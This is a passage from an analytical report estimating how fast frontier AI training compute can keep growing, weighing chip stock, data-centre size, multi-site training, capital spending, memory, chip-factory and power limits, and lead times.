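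The upper end of that range is implausible, probably because of the assumption about released models. If the world's AI users devoted only 7% of their compute to final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, the range would be 1% to 11%, with a midpoint of 3.3%. That midpoint is close to the 2.5% that Epoch AI estimated for frontier runs in 2025.

The next table puts the three assumptions side by side.

| Source | Published percentage | Percentage of what | Approximate run share |
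|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024 study) | 26% | Power capacity of US AI data centres in 2030 | 22% |
| AI 2027 | 20% | The leading company's own compute in late 2027 | 3.6% |
| Kumar and Manning | 5% to 50% | Training compute of all models released in a year | 1% to 11%, if final runs use 7% of AI compute |

The GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 runs suggest that a company can put a third to a half of its chips into one run for several months. For a company with 20% of the world's stock, that limits one run to about 7% to 10% of the stock. Epoch AI's 26% works better as an upper limit, because it is based on an unusually dominant company putting an unusually large share of its chips into one run.

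### The largest sites

A run also needs chips that can work together, which is simplest when they are all in one place. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100e. On the earlier projection, chip designers had sold about 47 million H100e by mid-November, and about 37 million were operating. Colossus 2 therefore held 3% to 4% of the world's compute.

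That is enough for the three-month run on 1.1 million H100e that the 5x trend implies for December 2026. A year later, the trend would require about 5.5 million H100e for a run of the same length. One site could supply them only if the largest site grew almost fourfold in a year.

Very large sites are hard to power. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the largest American campuses to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and considered more than 10 gigawatts in one area unlikely. A run using 26% of US capacity would need about 8 gigawatts, so it would probably have to be spread over several sites. A run at a share ceiling of 7% to 10% would also need more than one site, unless the largest site grew faster than the stock of compute.

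### Training across sites

Developers can spread pretraining over several sites by giving each one a copy of the model. At each step, the program divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site computes how its copy should change to predict its part better. The sites then exchange these changes, called gradients, and apply the combined result to every copy before starting the next batch.

The exchange takes time because signals need time to travel (latency) and a connection can carry only so much data per second (bandwidth). Epoch AI calculated in 2024 how large a run each of these would allow.

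Its latency estimate uses a hypothetical 11,000 km fibre-optic loop connecting major US data centres. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each update requires two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, reportedly the largest size used for GPT-4, the model can train on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

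A common rule for dividing training compute efficiently uses 20 tokens for each parameter, the adjustable numbers in the model. Processing one token takes about six operations per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, with *N* = *D*/20

With 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, this gives about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is more than 10,000 times the size of a December 2026 run on the 5x trend, so distance alone is clearly not the obstacle.

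Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters and stored each gradient as an 8-bit number. The exchange requires every site to send roughly twice the size of the full set of gradients:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits = 256 trillion bits

A single network switch of that time could carry 51.2 trillion bits per second, so each exchange would take about five seconds. In 300 days the sites could complete about 5 million updates and train on about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which is close to the right amount for a model of this size. The run would use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

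A shorter run lowers both limits. The calculated latency limit rises with the square of the run's length, so it would be about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a 100-day run. The bandwidth limit for the same run would be about 10²⁸ FLOP, only twice the size of the run that the trend projects for December 2026.

However, sites can be connected through more than one switch. Google had already built sites with 32 switches for outside traffic. If such sites were linked in a loop, each could use 16 switches for each of its two neighbours, which would cut the five-second exchange to 0.3 seconds. Epoch AI expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits per second to be possible by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The extra fibre and switches would cost little compared with the chips.

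These figures date from 2024, and the number of chips in a run has grown since. With 1.1 million H100e at Grok 4's utilisation, a 60-million-token batch would take about nine seconds on the 16-trillion-parameter model. A five-second exchange would be a serious delay unless the chips could do other work in the meantime. With five times as many chips, the computation would take less than two seconds, and even a 0.3-second exchange would start to matter. Larger batches would help, but beyond some size they make training less efficient, and Epoch AI was unsure what that size is.

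### What developers do now

Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and both Google and OpenAI have used multiple sites for later models. This shows that training across sites works at the frontier. Its limits are less clear because companies have said little about how far apart the sites were, how many chips each contributed or how much training slowed as a result.

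A single run also needs its chips to be on a suitable network. In April 2025, AI 2027 estimated that OpenAI could use about 100,000 H100s for a single pretraining run, though its fleet was several times larger. OpenAI rented its fleet from at least three cloud companies, and Dean doubted that the connections between their data centres were good enough for a larger run. A company that rents from many suppliers would have to get them to build fast links between their sites, whereas Google can connect its own.

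### Fleets with several kinds of chip

Chips of different designs are hard to combine in one pretraining run. Every part of a batch has to be finished before the next update, so faster chips wait for slower ones. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at about two-thirds of the H100's 8-bit speed. If each chip got the same amount of work, the H100s would be idle about a third of the time.

Engineers can reduce the waiting by giving faster chips more work. But each chip's actual speed changes with the task, so dividing work by rated speed may still leave some chips idle. Engineers also need separate software for each chip design, and must keep small differences in how the chips round numbers from disrupting training.

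Anthropic has the most mixed fleet of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips used about half of its power capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs using the rest. Trainium2 is less efficient than the other chips, so it supplied about 45% of the company's H100e. A run on a single kind of chip could therefore have used at most a little more than half of Anthropic's fleet. OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia chips, but they come from different generations. On Epoch AI's estimated mix, OpenAI's newer Blackwell chips supplied a little over 60% of the combined power of its Hoppers and Blackwells.

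Some new chips may be of little use for pretraining. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar presents test results for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for inference. The more such chips a company buys, the smaller the share of its fleet it can move from serving customers to a pretraining run.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this difficulty. Copies of the model attempt tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program, and a scoring system grades them. A separate group of chips uses the graded attempts to update the model. Generating the attempts, which is inference, can be most of the work, and the copies don't have to communicate with one another while they do it.

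The attempts are small. Sixty million tokens of plain text take up less than a gigabyte, whereas exchanging gradients for the 16-trillion-parameter model moves 32 terabytes per site. Every site still has to receive the updated model, which takes up 16 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, but copies can continue with a slightly old version while the new one arrives. If the copies fall too far behind, their attempts become less useful because they reflect mistakes the current model no longer makes.

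A slow chip also causes less trouble here, since it just produces fewer attempts. A developer could generate attempts on older chips, chips from several suppliers or hardware built for inference, and reserve its best-connected site for the updates. It could also use the chips that serve customers when demand is low. A run could then use computing power that the company could never have gathered for pretraining.

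The drawback of reinforcement learning is lower utilisation. Denain and Wu assume that it achieves at most about 20% of a chip's rated speed, compared with up to 35% for pretraining, so a run that relies on it performs fewer operations with the same share of the world's chips. AI 2027 forecasts that post-training will grow from 40% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. If training shifts even partway towards post-training, the size of the largest runs will depend less on connections between sites and more on competition for chips from customers and experiments.

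## Whether the compute stock could grow faster instead

If the world's stock of AI compute grew 4x or 5x a year, instead of the recent 2.5x to 3x, training compute could stay close to its trend without taking a larger share of the world's chips. The stock's growth depends on how many chips companies order and how many factories can make, and strong demand for training and inference might raise both.

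If additions to the compute stock started growing 4x a year, the stock itself would take time to reach that rate. If it had been growing 2.6x a year, it would grow 3.5x in the first year and 3.8x in the second. To make it grow 4x in the first year, chip designers would have to raise additions 4.9x that year.

### The surge of 2023

Additions to the compute stock have grown faster than this before, about sixfold in 2023, but from a very small base. Nvidia, which dominated the market, earned less than $40 billion from AI computing in the fiscal year of the surge, so its customers' spending must have risen by less than that. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so quadrupling it would take about $3 trillion more a year.

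The factories that package AI chips were also small. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, joins AI processors to their memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about 2.6x in 2024 but only 1.9x in 2025, even though TSMC added more wafers a month in the second year. Quadrupling the 2025 capacity would take about 210,000 more wafers a month, compared with about 44,000 for the 2023 capacity.

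A new chip also helped. An H100 has about three times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, so a customer who switched to H100s and bought twice as many chips got more than six times the computing power.

New chip generations still make additions to the compute stock grow faster, but not every year. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. If it doubled again in a year when spending grew 84%, additions would grow 3.7x. Nearly 4x growth in a single year is therefore quite possible, but sustaining it would require performance per dollar to roughly double every year, or spending to grow much faster.

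### The cost of growing 4x a year

The computing power that companies add each year equals what they spend multiplied by what a dollar buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar

Performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, and about 1.3x a year over a longer period. For additions to the compute stock to grow 4x a year, spending must therefore grow 2.7x (4/1.49) to 3.1x (4/1.3) a year. For additions to grow 5x a year, spending must grow 3.4x to 3.8x.

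The table starts with $1 trillion of capital expenditure (capex) on AI in 2027. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, here chips, data centres and their power supply. The percentages are relative to today's world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Year | Capex growing 1.7x a year | Capex growing 2.7x a year | Capex growing 3.1x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) |
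| 2028 | $1.7 trillion (1.4%) | $2.7 trillion (2%) | $3.1 trillion (3%) |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion (2%) | $7.3 trillion (6%) | $9.6 trillion (8%) |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion (4%) | $20 trillion (16%) | $30 trillion (25%) |

For comparison, all the world's investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that total data centre investment by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. On the cheaper path to 4x growth, companies would have to spend that much in 2029 alone.

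The 1.7x column roughly matches how fast the largest buyers have been increasing their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their capex has grown 1.7x a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 2.5x annual growth in computing power, which matches the measured rate for additions.

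Even 1.7x growth in spending may be hard to sustain. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of less than 1.4x. That forecast could prove too low, as the forecasts for 2026 did. In January, analysts expected AI capex of about $485 billion for the year, and by July they expected $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026). But if spending growth slowed to 1.4x while performance per dollar rose 1.49x, additions to the compute stock would grow only 2.1x.

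The calculation also assumes that higher demand doesn't change the price of chips. When factories are at full capacity, some of the extra spending raises prices instead of producing more chips. Prices could also fall, because chip designers have large profit margins. In 2025 the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion, less than half of what Nvidia alone earned from AI computing in nine months. Narrower margins might roughly double how much compute a dollar buys, but this could happen only once, and only if factories could make the additional chips.

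### Who would pay

Most of the money so far has come from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Until recently they could pay for new construction from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined cash capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle had been growing about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

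CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the quarter's results, reports that the four largest cloud companies' cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. Their combined capex exceeded their combined operating cash flow by $25 billion, although Microsoft's operating cash flow still covered its own capex.

Google and Meta ran short of cash sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports a quarterly shortfall of $9.1 billion at Google's parent company. A European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale made that quarter look worse than usual. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies Fitzgerald examined still generated $62 billion more cash than they invested, but this surplus had fallen 70% in a year.

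A profitable company can spend more than it takes in for years if others will lend to it or buy its shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. How much the companies would need from outside depends heavily on how fast capex grows. Suppose capex equals operating cash flow today and cash flow keeps growing 23% a year. If capex grows 1.7x a year, then after two years the companies would have to raise almost half of that year's capex from outside. If it grows 2.7x a year, they would have to raise nearly four-fifths.

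Lenders have been willing to finance AI developers too. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of it. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Five related data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts. Together these loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the Nvidia chief executive's high estimate of $50 billion for the full cost.

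Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $1 trillion over about two years. That spending would be a large contribution to the current pace of construction, but 4x growth would need $2.7 trillion in 2028 alone.

Some investors are already worried about data-centre spending. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, links this worry to the sharp fall in Meta's share price in October, which followed results that looked strong at first. The hyperscalers also share a risk, according to FactSet (2026), because they depend on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. If either developer could not pay its bills, several of the companies building data centres would lose income at the same time.

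The Information concludes that capital, not compute, has become the main bottleneck. TSMC disagrees, saying at its October 2026 earnings call that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked customers' finances, data-centre construction and power (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, in Korean). TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but parts shortages support its account of current demand. But capital would matter much more if spending had to nearly triple every year.

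### Memory and chip factories

An AI chip needs processor circuits, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of packaging and HBM in 2025. They used only about 12% of the advanced wafers that carry processor circuits, because phones, PCs and networking equipment also use them.

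Relieving one shortage has exposed another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. All three major makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out by May 2026. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

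The memory shortage will probably last for years. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year, according to a July report (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company still expected the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Memory makers also have a reason to expand more slowly than their customers would like. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of overcapacity, which would leave memory makers with expensive factories and too little work. Customers who pay for the production lines take on part of that risk.

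Advanced wafers offer more room for quick growth, because AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for existing capacity. If they used 12% of the supply in 2025, they could have increased their use about eightfold by taking all of it. But AI's share of wafers, like a training run's share of the compute stock, cannot exceed 100%. If total supply stayed the same, AI's use of wafers would reach that limit in 18 months growing at 4x a year, or in a little over two years at 2.5x. Better chips and new factories extend both times, though phone makers would stop giving up capacity long before AI had it all.

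TSMC is expanding quickly for a company whose total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Most of the new capacity will now go to advanced chips, and 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that output from the company's newest process should double in 2027. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박. But 郑 reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, couldn't say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

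These plans fall well short of what 4x growth would require. TSMC's capex for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, and forecasts for 2027 range from $75 billion to $90 billion, an increase of roughly 20% to 45%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but the additional factory it announced in October is due to start volume production only in the first half of 2028. TSMC has said that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Almost all the advanced chips that TSMC sells in 2027 will therefore come from factories that already exist or are close to completion.

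### Electricity

In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chip manufacturing did. It projected that US AI data centre capacity would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 gigawatts in 2030, or 47% a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and most of the world's AI compute is in the US. Developers have evidently found power faster than the study expected.

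Companies would need to find power much faster still for additions to the compute stock to grow 4x a year. Chips' energy efficiency improved about 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the power capacity that companies add each year would have to grow 3.1x annually, compared with 2x if additions to the compute stock keep growing 2.5x. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $7.3 trillion of spending in 2029 would pay for 146 gigawatts, almost as much as the 156 gigawatts that McKinsey projects for total data-centre demand in 2030. The $20 trillion of spending in 2030 would pay for about 400 gigawatts more. By comparison, all US power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

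Companies can build their own gas or solar plants. The 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a run's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a well-funded developer could afford it. Time is more likely to be the obstacle, because it estimated that a rapid expansion would take three to five years from the decision to build. Some data centre capacity is already arriving late, and Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because of delays by outside suppliers.

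### Lead times

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and a co-author argued that growth in compute would slow because of lead times, the delays between planning a project and putting its result to use. Investors cannot be sure that a system a thousand times larger will pay for itself, and an error would be ruinous, so they prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to complete, because a company that has outgrown the rental market has to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories.

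The essay estimates the lead time at each level of a developer's investment in compute.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
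| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay concludes from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applies this to OpenAI, which had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar system around 2030 on that trend, but around 2035 by the essay's estimate with longer lead times.

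The five-year delay seems too long. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding one year gives 3.9 years, or growth of 1.8x a year, and OpenAI would reach $1 trillion between 2032 and 2033. The essay gets a later date by letting the delays accumulate from one step to the next. It is also inconsistent about their size. Its closing discussion uses eight months per tenfold increase as the central estimate, instead of a year, and says the true figure might be four months.

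Even a modest delay would make 4x annual growth hard to maintain. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years. If each tenfold increase took a year longer, growth would fall to 2.4x a year. A delay of eight months would reduce it to 2.7x, and four months to 3.2x.

The essay includes several reasons to doubt its own argument. Investors might not have to wait for a finished system if better benchmarks or economic data let them predict its returns. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay to shorten many delays. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years.

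Since 2025, investors have been less cautious than the essay predicted. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2x trend that the essay predicted would slow. By the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it is clearly not waiting to see what each data centre earns before ordering the next. The largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. The essay predicted Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

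Data centres of about a gigawatt still take around two years to build, and chip factories take longer. If Hyperion is the largest site when it reaches 3.7 million H100e, the largest site's capacity will have grown about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026, more slowly than before. Lead times therefore seem a better reason to expect that supply can't accelerate quickly than to expect that investors will hold back.

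The argument also concerns a developer's total compute rather than its largest run. The essay's forecast was that training compute would keep growing 5x a year for another one to two years as developers gave more of their chips to training.

### Could AI speed up the buildout?

AI revenue is the most promising source of money for faster growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach about $2.8 trillion a year in August 2029, well under half of the $7.3 trillion of capex that 4x growth would require that year. If it kept growing as fast as it did in the first eight months of 2026, roughly 6.5x a year, it would reach $4.5 trillion by August 2028.

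Such revenue could support very large investments, especially since a chip earns money for several years. But $4.5 trillion is almost 4% of today's world output, so two companies would have to become a large part of the world economy in two years. Epoch AI similarly thinks capex could keep more than doubling each year from $1 trillion only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. That is possible, and anyone who expects it soon should also expect the compute stock to grow faster. Even then, spending would rise before chip production did, so some of the extra money would at first go to higher chip prices.

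AI could also help engineers design better chips. If capex kept growing 1.7x a year, performance per dollar would have to grow 2.4x a year for additions to the compute stock to grow 4x. It has recently grown 1.49x a year. Much of chip design is done on computers, so AI systems can contribute without waiting for new machinery. Better designs might also need less of whatever is scarce. So far, however, designers have put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

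Construction is harder to speed up. Edelman acknowledges that AI systems could plan projects and robots could do some of the building, but calls these effects very speculative. A determined company can save a lot of time on a data centre even without robots, as Colossus 1 shows. Chip factories depend on specialised machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing them and reaching full output brings the total to about two years. To shorten that substantially, AI would also have to speed up work at ASML and its suppliers, and companies would first have to build the robots to do that work.

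Some economic models suggest that the world should already be investing far more in AI. In GATE, a model of AI automation, more compute lets AI do more of the economy's work, which raises output and makes further investment worthwhile. The optimal investment in AI today in the model is $25 trillion, about 25 times current annual capex and a fifth of world output.

Edelman's essay calls the result dubious. The gains from so much compute are very uncertain, and an investor who could lose trillions has good reason to invest in stages. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers responded with disbelief. GATE also doesn't explicitly model most of the delays that occur because one stage of construction must finish before the next begins. Even if $25 trillion were the right amount to invest, most of the factories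 it paid for could not produce chips for at least two years.

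## When training growth would have to slow

Epoch AI's September 2025 estimate put a frontier run at 2.5% of the world's AI compute. Starting from that share, the formula for the time left gives the date when a run would reach any ceiling, if training compute grows 5x a year while run length and utilisation stay fixed. The table uses three ceilings. The first, 10%, is roughly the most one run could take at a company with a fifth of the world's stock. The second, 26%, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study and assumes an unusually dominant company. At the third, 100%, a single run would use every AI chip in the world.

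| Share ceiling | Years left, stock growing 2.5x | Date | Years left, stock growing 3x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | September 2027 | 2.7 | Mid-2028 |
| 26% | 3.4 | Early 2029 | 4.6 | Spring 2030 |
| 100% | 5.3 | Early 2031 | 7.2 | Late 2032 |

These dates are calculated from the stated assumptions and are not published forecasts. Each is the date when a frontier training run's share of the world's AI compute reaches its ceiling. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the total stock.

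The stock will probably grow closer to 2.5x a year than to 3x. At 2.6x, the dates in the 2.5x column would be only one to four months later. But 3x growth is still possible, since the stock tripled in 2025.

The 10% ceiling assumes a company larger than any today. OpenAI might have 18% of the operating chips at the end of 2027 if its data centres open on time, and a third to a half of that share is 6% to 9% of the total. With a 7% ceiling and the stock growing 2.5x, training growth would have to slow as early as March 2027.

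### Starting from December 2026 instead

That early date is hard to reconcile with more recent data. If the run share was 2.5% in September 2025 and doubled every year, it would be about 6% in December 2026. But a three-month run as large as the 5x trend implies for that month would need only 2.1% to 2.6% of the stock.

The most likely explanation is that the 2.5% figure was too high. It fits the older count, which included only Nvidia's chips. Working backwards from 2.6% in December 2026 gives a share of about 1.1% in September 2025.

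With the lower starting share, every date in the table is about 14 months later. A run would reach the 10% ceiling in late 2028 if the stock grows 2.5x a year, or in the summer of 2029 if it grows 3x. It would reach 26% in spring 2030 or mid-2031, respectively.

These later dates are more credible because they use the newer chip count, but they rely on a run that nobody outside the companies can confirm, and they assume it lasts three months. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that frontier training had reportedly stabilised at around two months. A two-month run of the same size would need about 1.65 million H100e, which is 3.9% of the stock and more than the largest known data centre holds. The dates would then come about seven months earlier if the stock grows 2.5x a year.

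### Which assumptions matter most

The next table returns to the 2.5% starting share and the 26% ceiling, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the date, stock growing 2.5x | Effect on the date, stock growing 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Runs lengthen 1.4x a year for two more years | 1.0 year later | 1.3 years later |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 60% | 0.6 years later | 0.8 years later |
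| Present run share is 1.25% | 1.0 year later | 1.4 years later |
| Present run share is 5% | 1.0 year earlier | 1.4 years earlier |
| Share ceiling is 10% | 1.4 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |
| Training compute grows 4x a year | 1.6 years later | 3.6 years later |
| Training compute grows 6x a year | 0.7 years earlier | 1.2 years earlier |

The date when training runs reach the ceiling depends most on how fast training compute grows. If training compute grows 4x a year and the stock grows 3x, runs reach the ceiling after 8.1 years. If they grow 6x and 2.5x, runs reach it after 2.7 years. Both training growth rates lie within Epoch AI's 90% interval. The share of the stock that a run uses today is uncertain by a factor of four, from 1.25% to 5%, but this changes the date by only two to three years.

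Training growth is also the input with the weakest recent evidence, so better data on the size of frontier runs would narrow the range of dates more than a better count of the world's chips would.

Slower training growth postpones the date when developers reach the ceiling, but only because some of the slowdown has already happened. If the true rate is now 4x a year, it has already fallen by a fifth from 5x.

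If runs stop getting longer, that could have the same effect. Part of the 5x annual growth in training compute came from runs lengthening by 1.4x a year, which Epoch AI expects to stop around 2027. If developers kept adding computing power to each run at the old pace, training compute would then grow 5/1.4, or 3.6x a year. With the stock growing 2.5x a year, the share used by a frontier run would take 6.6 years to rise from 2.5% to the 26% ceiling. To keep growth at 5x, developers would have to build their clusters faster or spread each run over more of them, as Epoch AI suggests they might.

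Longer runs, better utilisation and 4-bit arithmetic are temporary sources of growth, but together they could increase training compute almost ninefold. That would delay the slowdown by 3.1 years if the stock of AI compute grows 2.5x a year, or by 4.2 years if it grows 3x. All three would have to succeed completely, though, and there is little sign so far that the largest runs are getting longer again.

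### A sharp or gradual slowdown

The formula implies a sudden change when the run share reaches its ceiling. This would happen if developers could keep doubling their share at an acceptable cost until then.

Growth would slow more gradually if each increase in the share were harder to obtain than the last. A simple way to model this is a logistic curve, in which growth weakens in proportion to how much of the available room is gone:

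growth rate of the run share = ln 2 × (1 − run share / share ceiling)

When the share is tiny, the term in brackets is almost one and the share doubles every year. When the share is half the ceiling, it grows at half that continuous rate, or about 1.4x a year. As it approaches the ceiling, its growth approaches zero.

The following illustration compares the two paths with a 26% ceiling and the stock growing 2.5x a year.

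| Year | Run share, sharp slowdown | Training growth | Run share, gradual slowdown | Training growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | | 2.5% | |
| 1 | 5% | 5.0x | 4.6% | 4.6x |
| 2 | 10% | 5.0x | 7.8% | 4.3x |
| 3 | 20% | 5.0x | 12.0% | 3.9x |
| 4 | 26% | 3.3x | 16.4% | 3.4x |
| 5 | 26% | 2.5x | 20.1% | 3.1x |
| 6 | 26% | 2.5x | 22.7% | 2.8x |

On the gradual path, growth starts to fall in the first year, long before the run share nears its ceiling. After three years, the largest run is 40% smaller than it would be on the sharp path. After six years it is only 13% smaller, because the run share is close to the same ceiling on both paths.

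The prices developers have paid for extra compute are evidence for a gradual slowdown. Google is paying SpaceX about three times the typical long-term price of 2025, even though no developer yet uses much more than a tenth of the world's AI chips. The cost of each extra chip should also rise within a company, because a larger training run takes chips from increasingly valuable work.

Neither curve will be smooth. A company makes only a few very large runs, and its computing power jumps when a new data centre opens. Growth could be well above 5x one year and below 2x the next, even if the underlying trend changed gradually.

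### What would be visible first

Estimates of training compute would be among the last indicators to show a slowdown. If growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, the largest run would be half as large as the old trend predicted after one year, and a quarter as large after two. Outside estimates may not be accurate enough to detect a twofold difference. When OpenAI studied training compute in 2018, it aimed only to get within a factor of two or three of the true figures, and companies disclose less now.

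An earlier slowdown was hard to see for this reason. Growth in the largest runs slowed around 2018, but even with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI's 80% interval for the date of the slowdown ran from October 2016 to August 2019.

Each developer's total computing power should give an earlier warning of a slowdown. While OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals grow faster than the world's stock, their biggest runs can too, without taking chips from other work. Once the totals grow no faster than the stock, the runs can outgrow it only by taking chips from inference and experiments. Chip rental prices may give a warning even sooner, because a developer has to outbid other users before it gains their chips. But demand for inference could also raise prices without any increase in training.

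The size of the largest data centre is easier to observe than the size of a training run, but in 2027 it could wrongly suggest that training growth is slowing. According to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no site will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the record to return to its earlier trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when sites such as QTS Cedar Rapids open.

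During that pause, a three-month run on the 5x trend would outgrow Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e around March 2027. A developer could keep the run at one site until about October by extending it to 8.6 months, or it could use several sites. If developers did neither, training growth would slow because no site was large enough, even though the run share was still far below its ceiling. That slowdown could reverse as soon as a larger site opened.

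A developer might also choose a smaller run because other uses of its chips are more valuable, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. One small flagship model is therefore weak evidence of a limit. The evidence would be stronger if several developers' largest runs fell behind the trend while chip rental prices were high and those developers' total compute was growing no faster than the world's.

### Current forecasts

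The longest current forecast, in Epoch AI's 2025 report, is that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030. Epoch AI generally extended recent trends unless there was an obvious reason for them to stop. It found that companies' spending plans supported the trend until at least 2028, so the forecast for the last two years relied more heavily on extrapolation. It listed a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a change before 2030.

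If training compute grew 5x a year, a run's share of the world's AI compute would have to approach or exceed 26%, unless longer runs and better utilisation helped substantially. At 4x a year, with the stock growing 2.5x, a share that started at 2.5% would reach only about 19% by the start of 2030.

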